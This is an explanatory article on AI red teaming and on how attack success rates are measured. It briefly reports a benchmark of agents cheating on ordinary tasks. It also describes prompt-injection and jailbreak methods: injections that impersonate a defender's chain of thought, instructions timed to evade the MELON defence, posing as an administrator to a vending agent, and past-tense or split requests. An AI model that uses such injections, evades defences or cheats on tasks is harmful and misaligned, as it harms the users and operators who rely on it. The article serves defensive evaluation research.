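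OpenAI got past this with a great deal of computing power and a supply of opposing models to train against. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained mainly on prompt injection. In each round, a program picks a task, a defending model and one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email. It also sets a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outsider. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees the results and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the defender falls for the attack, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. Both models update before the next round.

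This arrangement is called self-play. As the defenders learn to resist one trick, the attacker has to find another. Early in training, GPT-Red told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later it planted text that imitated the defender's chain of thought, which some defenders treated as their own reasoning.

When GPT-Red faced a single opponent, it again became repetitive and settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers found that a group of defenders with different strengths worked better, because no single trick beat them all. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. This method gets variety from the opponents rather than from a grid or a term in the reward.

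GPT-Red also has more information than most real attackers would. It can test its drafts on the target, and during training it often had access to the probabilities of the target's words as well as the words themselves. This makes it a demanding test, but its success rates are a weaker guide to what an outsider with an ordinary account could do.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which place the attack in the user's own message, now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol about once in 2,000 attempts. The model had trained against the same attacker, which makes that figure less impressive. Wallace and colleagues report a harder test of injections hidden in other material, using GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole areas of work that they had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted about 50% to 89% of those attacks, depending on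 the set. It also resisted every attack from a 2025 public competition, although people had written those attacks for older models.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so nobody can use it to attack real systems. Outside researchers therefore can't run it on other companies' models or check how much of GPT-5.6's resistance would hold against an attacker that OpenAI hadn't trained.

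## What do people find that automated attackers miss, and the reverse?

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people who had attacked AI agents with prompt injections in a public competition in late 2025. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the competition, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as the people when it could not test its attack first. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in general, because people may think of kinds of attack that it never considers.

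The comparison may also have been unfair to the human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes the competition, reports that the organisers built a benchmark from 2,679 human attacks, taking up to nine successful ones for each model and type of bad behaviour. If OpenAI replayed attacks that people had aimed at other models, the human score partly measures how well old attacks work on a new target. GPT-Red, by contrast, wrote new attacks and could practise on GPT-5.1.

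### Twelve defences and a fixed attack

A few months earlier, people had outperformed automated attackers in a similar comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. Another three train the model on known attacks, and four scan for malicious text. The last two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. One, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON attributes the instructions to the material rather than the user.

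The researchers tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning for some defences and, for others, used a search in which a language model rewrites its most promising attempts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The table gives their results on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent does office and travel tasks and encounters a planted instruction meant to redirect it. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the test.

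| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
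| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time with no defence, so any defence added to it would have got a perfect score. Developers may also train on attacks much like the ones in the test. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%.

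Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence. When the researchers provided a full description, the search quickly learned to write instructions that apply only when the agent is doing its real task and not when it is summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. A list of attacks written before MELON existed would be unlikely to include this trick.

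PIGuard held up best of the filters, but it cut Gemini's score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%, so some of the filter's apparent strength may come from blocking too much.

### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors beat every challenge by writing injections by hand, watching how the agent reasoned and acted, and trying again.

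Human competitors and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one competitor succeeded in each scenario, though no individual succeeded in all of them. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, using up to 800 queries on each. Much of this gap is due to the number of people, because up to several hundred competitors tried each scenario with their own ideas, while the search ran only once on each. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several shorter runs might have worked better than one long one.

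The results are much closer when the search is compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search beat the other two people. The comparison is still rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. A company that can hire only one tester probably won't get results that match the crowd's.

The crowd was also fairly cheap, at $500 in prizes per challenge, though this excludes the unpaid hours of participants who won nothing. An automated search needs no prize money and can run again the next day on a new version of the product.

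People have been better at inventing new attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw the automated search try encodings, other languages and text disguised as system logs, but they noticed no completely new strategy. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists several tricks that people discovered and automated methods had not come up with on their own, such as putting a forbidden request in the past tense or splitting it into pieces. But people often miss the strange but effective strings that methods like GCG find by using a model's weights.

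This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI says that imitating the target's chain of thought was a new attack when GPT-Red found it, although another group discovered it at about the same time.

### People who write scripts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion to Nasr and colleagues. They work at Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, a free website where people try to break language models set up as puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the user has to make a chatbot reveal a secret it has been instructed to keep. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles, from February 2024 to March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

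"Automated" here mostly means a person wrote a script. In more than half of the 347 automated cases, the same user had also attacked the puzzle by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight, so much of the difference may come from persistence. One automated session tried 614 versions of a request for a hidden database table, and the last one worked, partly because it misspelled the table's name. Few people would try that many by hand. On a different puzzle, someone working by hand got the secret in 12 attempts by asking for it as the answer to a riddle.

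The 22-point gap is a poor estimate of what a tester would gain by automating, because users chose their own methods. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled already. Users also had no reason to write one for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes, so scripts were used disproportionately on hard puzzles, which would make automation look worse. The researchers inferred who was using a script from the timing, volume and content of the messages, and acknowledge that they probably mislabelled some manual sessions.

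Speed is even harder to compare. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual attacks were about 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but their medians, 1.5 minutes for manual attacks and 11.6 for automated, give a ratio of nearly eight. They also note that easy puzzles explain part of the difference.

The two studies are compatible because Nasr and colleagues compared a crowd with a program that chose its own attacks, while Mulla and colleagues compared people who had scripts with people who didn't. Both results fit a division of labour in which a person finds a promising idea and a program tries hundreds of variations on it. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests also support this division, since combinations chosen by an expert did far better than random ones against the weaker models, though neither kind broke the strongest.

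Models can now solve some of these puzzles without help. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark of 70 challenges, on which the best models solved up to 61%. They were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on the difficult ones.

Automated attackers can cover more ground than people can. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that in Franco's tests of three Claude models, automated attackers elicited 3,217 confirmed harmful replies, including some in every category of harm, with no human expert involved.

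### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Human testers may find their work harder as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues studied this by using models of different abilities as stand-ins for people. They removed the safety training from 22 models and had them attack 29 targets with methods such as PAIR and TAP, producing results for more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They measured ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

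More capable models were better attackers and, for the most part, harder targets. Success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. The researchers fitted a curve to this pattern, which for a typical target is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The gap is logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). This function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% on the test counts for as much as going from 50% to 68%. When the attacker and target score equally, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%.

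Panfilov and colleagues then assumed that a human red teamer is equivalent to an attacker that scores 89.8%. By their formula, that person would succeed about 64% of the time against a target that scores 80%, 11% against one at 95%, and 2% against one at 98%. They conclude that human red teaming will become less effective once models surpass human ability.

No people took part in this experiment, though, and the forecast depends on treating a person as a model with a particular test score. People learn from one request to the next and reuse a trick that worked, which the four attack methods do not do. In AISI's competition with Gray Swan, where the attackers were people, a model's capability explained little of how well it resisted. Among Panfilov's targets, four early Llama models were also far more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them for safety.

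Work from 2026 raises another problem for the forecast. Training aimed at attacking turned GPT-Red, which began as a copy of GPT-5.5, into a much better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their framework might not capture such a jump. Franco also found that attacks succeeded more often against Claude Fable 5.1 than against the older Fable 5, although the two faced different attackers, so new models won't necessarily be harder to break. AISI's experts still got past a leading model's safeguards in May 2026.

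The direction of the forecast still seems plausible for a person who types a few prompts without any tools. Testers may increasingly spend their time choosing what to attack and judging the results. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. People gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT-Red worked out how to pose as a trusted administrator and achieved all three goals.

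Judging the results is also getting harder. Ahmad and colleagues note that as models give more sophisticated answers, people need more knowledge to tell how risky an answer is.

### From a tester's finding to a repeatable test

OpenAI, for example, combined the two approaches in its work on the image generator DALL-E 3. It first let outside testers explore freely. They found weaknesses in several areas, including images that could spread misinformation, pictures of self-harm and jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit images.

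Staff then had to decide which findings broke the rules. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a key challenge after any campaign, because sometimes no existing policy covers what a tester has found. The company then has to write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do, and a program can't make that decision by counting successful attacks.

For some of the problem areas, OpenAI used the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more like them. For example, if a tester found that DALL-E 3 would make a fake news photograph of a flooded polling station, GPT-4 could change the disaster, the place and the wording to produce hundreds of similar requests.

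In DALL-E 3, a language model turns the user's request into a prompt for the image generator. OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable. The company could then test later versions with the same prompts and classifier, which is faster and cheaper than bringing the testers back.

The larger set is less varied than its size suggests, because a thousand prompts generated from 20 seeds mostly test 20 ideas. A high score on them is little evidence about weaknesses that no tester found. The classifier in this process also checked text rather than finished pictures, so it could miss visual synonyms like those that red teamers had used against DALL-E's defences.

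### Harms that are hard to grade

Some human-computer interaction researchers worry about what such datasets leave out. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that current red teaming tends to focus on harms that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy, and to give less attention to harms such as treating a dialect as inferior.

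They base that claim on earlier research, but their own interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets partly support it. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single messages and replies, although some harms emerge over a long conversation. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One interviewee found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few. None of the 22 had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, and they rarely considered whether a reply might be more dangerous for a teenager than for an adult.

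Grading was often difficult even for the people who had designed the tests. Two interviewees couldn't decide whether a model that supplied Ed Sheeran's lyrics had violated copyright. Another was unsure about prompts on smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. An automated judge still gives a verdict in such cases, and the resulting number doesn't show that the grading was uncertain.

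Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to academic datasets than to what large companies do. Some of these gaps are due more to researchers' choices than to automation. For example, some researchers test only single messages, although reasoning models can already hold ten-turn conversations with a target at little cost. The limits of grading are harder to overcome, because an automated attacker can learn only from harms that its judge detects.

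The main argument for automation is scale. One interviewee had helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far more than his team could pay people to read. Ahmad and colleagues point out that human campaigns are expensive and that their findings go out of date as a product changes. A developer can rerun an automated test after every update, which also spares people from reading a lot of disturbing material. But rerunning the test won't make it cover harms that its designers left out.

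*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement and help testers develop their skills. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest starting from the situations of particular groups, such as teenagers who use chatbots as companions, and assessing whole conversations. Developers could use those conversations as seeds, as OpenAI did with its testers' prompts, if they could find a judge able to recognise the harm.

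## When can two attack success rates be compared?

In July, Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons, with success rates as high as 88%, according to Constantin (2026) in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. In November, Gray Swan estimated a 2.9% chance that a single attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse.

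The tests differed in more than their dates, so the figures don't show that safeguards became thirty times better in four months. The five turns alone make a large difference. If each of five messages had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 88% of conversations.

### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to explain when two attack success rates can be compared. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. A doctor who calls the new drug better based on this result is also claiming that other patients would do as well, and that three-year survival is the right measure of "better" even if the drug has side effects or costs too much.

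Suppose the trial had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The comparison would be worthless however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the equivalent mistake is common in red teaming.

When a researcher reports that one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, each percentage is an estimate of an underlying quantity, which statisticians call an *estimand*. Three choices define the estimand: the criteria for success, the distribution of attack goals (which harmful requests the attacker might make, and how often), and the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. Changing any of these can change the percentage a great deal. For example, Beutel and colleagues' 79% success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell to about 3% under a stricter definition of success.

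Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a comparison. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. The trial with mismatched years fails this requirement. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that each percentage accurately measures its own quantity. A trial with matching years would fail this requirement if the hospital had lost track of which patients had died.

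A tester who only wants to know whether a model can ever produce a certain dangerous reply does not need an attack success rate, because one example is enough to show that it can.

### One try or 392

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. It does not change the forbidden request but varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as *temperature*, which sets how random the choice is. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, the attack that swaps tokens.

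Chouldechova and colleagues checked how Huang's team had calculated the two percentages. For GCG, the team took one reply to each request. For Generation Exploitation, it took eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge to assess.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

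1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A request that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in 100 tries. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance. If one success is enough to count, a model that refuses 99 times out of 100 can look almost defenceless, and anyone can raise a jailbreak's reported success rate by trying it more often.

To measure the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, collecting 49 replies to each request at every setting. The share of individual replies that succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 replies rose with temperature. Random settings had helped mainly because the attacker got many tries.

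They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so their scores aren't exactly comparable. Still, a sophisticated jailbreak ought to beat a plain request given the same number of tries, and it isn't clear that any of these did.

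The right number of tries depends on the purpose of the test. One try is a fair model of a casual user, and several hundred is closer to a patient attacker with a script. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses a cost in dollars instead, which avoids fixing the number of tries in advance.

Researchers also differ on whether the attacker may choose a different jailbreak for each request. Suppose three jailbreaks each work on a different third of the requests. An attacker who can use whichever one works will succeed on every request, while the best single jailbreak will succeed on only a third. Researchers have called both kinds of rate "Top-1". A jailbreak may also do better on the requests its designers tuned it on than on new ones, so success rates on these two sets of requests are not comparable.

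### When some requests are harder than others

The formula is correct for a set of requests only if all of them are equally likely to succeed. In practice, a model may nearly always answer one request and never answer another. The table shows how much this matters for three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Requests broken after 1 try each | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
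| A: every request works 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| B: a tenth of requests work 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| C: a twentieth of requests always work, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Models A and B have the same rate after one try, but B's rate never rises above 10%. Model C looks the worst after one try and the best after 100. Unless all the requests are equally hard, putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates what repeated tries achieve. To get the 100-try rate, a tester needs separate results for each request.

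The same effect explains the Llama experiment. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. The average success rate per try hardly changed, but more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

Differences in difficulty also make it hard to compare success rates between subjects. If a model complies more often with requests about adult content than with requests about hate speech, the adult-content requests may simply have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in the other. The comparison would mean more if both sets of requests came from real users, because it would show how often the model complies with each kind in practice.

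### Requests that nobody needs to refuse

A test can also go wrong because its "harmful" requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. With no jailbreak, the models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests, and 80% or more in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, rather than asking it to do so. In the sample replies that Chu's team published, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

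Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks for political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such activities. A high score on these requests is weak evidence of whether either model would have run a forbidden campaign.

### When the judge is wrong

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real successes that it catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

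sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α).

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. A model with a true attack success rate of 5% gets a measured rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25%. More than half of those measured successes are failed attacks that the judge counted as successes. A model with a true rate of 10% gets a measured rate of 13.5%. Its true rate is twice the first model's, but its measured rate is less than one and a half times as high.

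Someone who knows the judge's error rates can undo this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured success rate, then dividing by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. That turns 9.25% back into 5%. But the correction requires accurate error rates. A tester who thinks the false-positive rate is 4% when it is 5% will get 6.1%.

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, it only shrinks the measured difference between them, but if its error rates differ, it can create a difference where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first model and misses more successes on the second.

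The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried a jailbreak on Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The attack can also affect the judge's verdict. Jailbreaks that add gibberish to a request may make the target reply with confused, invented material, which some judges count as a success.

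Newer judges still make many mistakes. The judges for FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. The leaderboard's 75% threshold was therefore probably stricter than it looked. If those errors fell evenly across all attacks, a jailbreak would have had to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach it.

Franco's quick scorer had the opposite problem. Without the panel of judges that checked its results, the study would have reported more than six times as many successes for the PAIR attacks on Claude Opus 4.8. The panel could also be wrong, so this ratio isn't the scorer's error rate.

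### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, each covering 54 models. An attack is a jailbreak of one or more messages that seeks help with a weapon, and the score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. These scores are best for comparing models on the same benchmark. In chemistry, Astra scored 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%, and Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. Astra's higher score in biology, 2.9%, could reflect better attacks rather than weaker safeguards.

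The scores are less useful for predicting what a persistent attacker could do. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of breaking Astra's chemical safeguards at least once and a 95% chance of breaking Neon's. The fourfold gap between their single-attempt success rates would shrink to less than twofold. If a few requests account for most of the breaks, both 50-attempt figures would be lower.

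The judge's accuracy matters a great deal at rates this low. A judge with the 2.3% false-positive rate that FAR.AI found would produce a higher success rate than Astra's chemical score even if every attack had failed.

The tracker also covers Gray Swan's public competitions, which count each user message as an attempt. If a competitor breaks a model on the tenth message of a conversation, the attack success rate is 10%, but it would be 100% if the whole conversation counted as one attempt.

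In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. That rate describes hardly any individual attacker. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, got a break. If every message had had a 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 100 would have been 94% likely to get at least one break, and people sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. Either a small group sent most of the messages, or some people were far better at getting breaks than others.

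The competition is a better guide to how the models rank, because Gray Swan hides which model is which. Break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A lower rate in the next competition would not by itself show that models had improved, because the attackers would be different.

Another of the tracker's scores measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Nobody attacks the agent in this test, so the score isn't an attack success rate and can't be ranked alongside one. Gray Swan runs each variant five times, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports this as gaming the system in 0.8% of scenarios, but a single scenario would be 4% of the 25.

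Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also stops outsiders from checking them as Chouldechova and colleagues checked Chu's. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red teaming and safety training for models, so the company also has a commercial interest in the field.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

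Artificial Analysis calculates its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, from the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. The attacks include common adversarial techniques, and an attack succeeds whenever the model fails to refuse, whether its answer is dangerous or useless.

The index gives refusals more weight, but two models with the same score can still differ a lot in how easy they are to attack. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones. The second model would have answered twice as many harmful requests as the first. For questions about attacks, the refusal rate by itself is more useful than the index.

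Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, and open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. This is reasonable for comparing what a motivated attacker could get, because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off. It is a poor way to compare refusal training, because a closed model's high score may come from a filter that blocked requests before the model saw them. Its index also leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, so a high score is no evidence of how a model handles them.

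Two scores from tests with the same name may not be comparable either. One part of the index is FORTRESS-AA, for which Artificial Analysis reports refusals. In the original FORTRESS, Scale Labs has a panel of judge models grade each reply against criteria written for that prompt, and reports a risk score. Similarly, Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends HarmBench requests without any of the attack methods that Mazeika and colleagues used, and it uses a different classifier as judge. A good result there shows only that a model refuses when someone asks openly.

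### What a report has to state

A model's name isn't enough to identify what a test measured. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers several versions that shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. An early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

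A report also needs the date of the test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to the same biology questions over time. Most of the models hardly changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

Cisco's *proprietary problems*, an analysis of 15 models, suggests publishing a separate success rate for each family of attack strategies, with a label showing how much data supports it. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define what they are measuring, check that answering each request would be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each kind of attack.

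A usable report on the chatbot that explains laboratory protocols might state that on 3 November the version on sale, with all its filters on, gave a correct forbidden protocol for 12 of 200 requests, or 6%. With only 200 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3.5% to 10%. The report would also state that the attackers had ordinary accounts and ten tries at each request, that nobody had tuned the attacks on those requests, and that two biologists had checked a sample of the judge's decisions and found how often it wrongly recorded a success and how often it wrongly recorded a failure.

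Another team that allowed 50 tries still couldn't compare its result with that 6%. If the first team had also published the outcome of every try, both teams could work out their rates for ten tries and compare those. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. For their own study, they had to run new experiments because the records from earlier ones were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

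## How is the seriousness of a vulnerability judged?

If the chatbot that explains laboratory protocols gives a forbidden protocol for 12 of 200 requests, the developer still needs to know how serious those 12 answers are. Most may repeat an undergraduate manual, while one contains the step that amateurs usually get wrong. An attack success rate counts them all equally, so somebody has to rate how serious each one is. The developer uses the ratings to help decide what to fix first and what to tell governments. In June 2026, a leading model was unavailable to all its users for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was.

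### A number and a reason

In the simplest method, the tester rates the severity and gives a reason. The rating may be a level from low to high or a number on a Likert scale, for example from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe).

An expert's explanation for a rating is often more useful than the rating itself. Two microbiologists may both give a protocol a 4, one because the instructions are accurate and the other because the organism is frightening even though the instructions are poor. The ratings are also ordered but not evenly spaced, so the step from 4 to 5 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2. An average of 3 could mean that every expert was mildly worried, or that half saw nothing wrong and half saw a catastrophe.

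Some of the first ratings collected on a large scale came from people with no special expertise. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack language models and published 38,961 of the attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. When other workers rated a sample of the conversations, they agreed poorly about which attacks had succeeded.

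The workers rated how successful an attack was, not how much damage it could do. A worker who spent twenty minutes getting a polite model to swear might reasonably rate that a 4. The attacks also ranged from getting the model to use offensive language to getting its help with subtly unethical behaviour, and people disagree about how bad such things are. For the most dangerous subjects, a crowdworker has little way of telling whether the model's instructions would work.

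### Rating the request and the reply separately

Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, tries to reduce this disagreement by splitting the rating in two. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the method.

Graders first score the "request posture", meaning what the user asked for. They do this before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an ambiguous request look malicious and a harmless one makes it look innocent. They then score "capability uplift" by asking what the user would still have to supply to do harm. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

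The two scores combine into a rating of P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). If the request was clearly harmful, even a little help counts as a failure, while the model can give more help before failing if the request was innocent. For example, supplying a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation because an attacker may split a job into harmless-looking requests whose answers add up to a complete tool.

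Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask a chatbot about hacking are developers, students and defenders, so a model that refuses by default does more harm here than in most subjects. Their graders write about the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

The scanner example also shows a limit of the method. An attacker who claims to be checking his own code gets the same scanner as one who names a target, and it works equally well for both. Scale AI's graders try to look past cover stories by scoring what a request asks for, but "check my own code" may be a cover story, and nothing in the prompt would reveal it. The rating is therefore a better measure of how badly the model misjudged what it could see than of the damage that might follow. The measure of misjudgment may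 be more useful to a developer deciding what to train the model to refuse.

Oathout and colleagues also tested six models on 1,849 prompts in September 2026. One model whose weights anyone can download broke the rules in its replies to 44% of them, while every closed model from a leading developer did so on less than 16%. An automated judge decided only whether each reply broke the rules, so the 44% does not distinguish critical findings from medium ones. The company has an interest in showing that customers need expert graders. It opens its post with a week of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation regulator, then acknowledges that none was a cyberattack. Customers would benefit from asking how often two of the company's graders, working separately, give the same rating.

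### The score for software flaws

For about two decades, computer security has had a common severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each software flaw a number from 0 to 10. ProperSky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score* lists the bands as low (up to 3.9), medium (from 4.0), high (from 7.0) and critical (from 9.0).

Log4Shell, a famous flaw that became public in December 2021, has a score of 10. It was in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. According to Oracle's security alert, the flaw received this score because an attacker could exploit it easily, over a network and without logging in, and could take over Log4j and seriously affect other products as well.

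In version 3.1 of CVSS, which Oracle used, an analyst puts each property of the flaw into a category, and the standard gives each category a number. For Log4Shell, the part of the score that reflects ease of exploitation is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9.

The four fractions stand for an attack that works over a network, has low complexity, requires no account and doesn't need a victim to click on anything. A separate formula turns the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether an attacker can read data, change it or make it unavailable) into an impact score of about 6.0. Because Log4Shell affects more than the component that contains it, the standard multiplies the total by 1.08. That gives 10.7, which the standard caps at 10. If an attacker had needed physical access to the machine, the score would have been 7.6.

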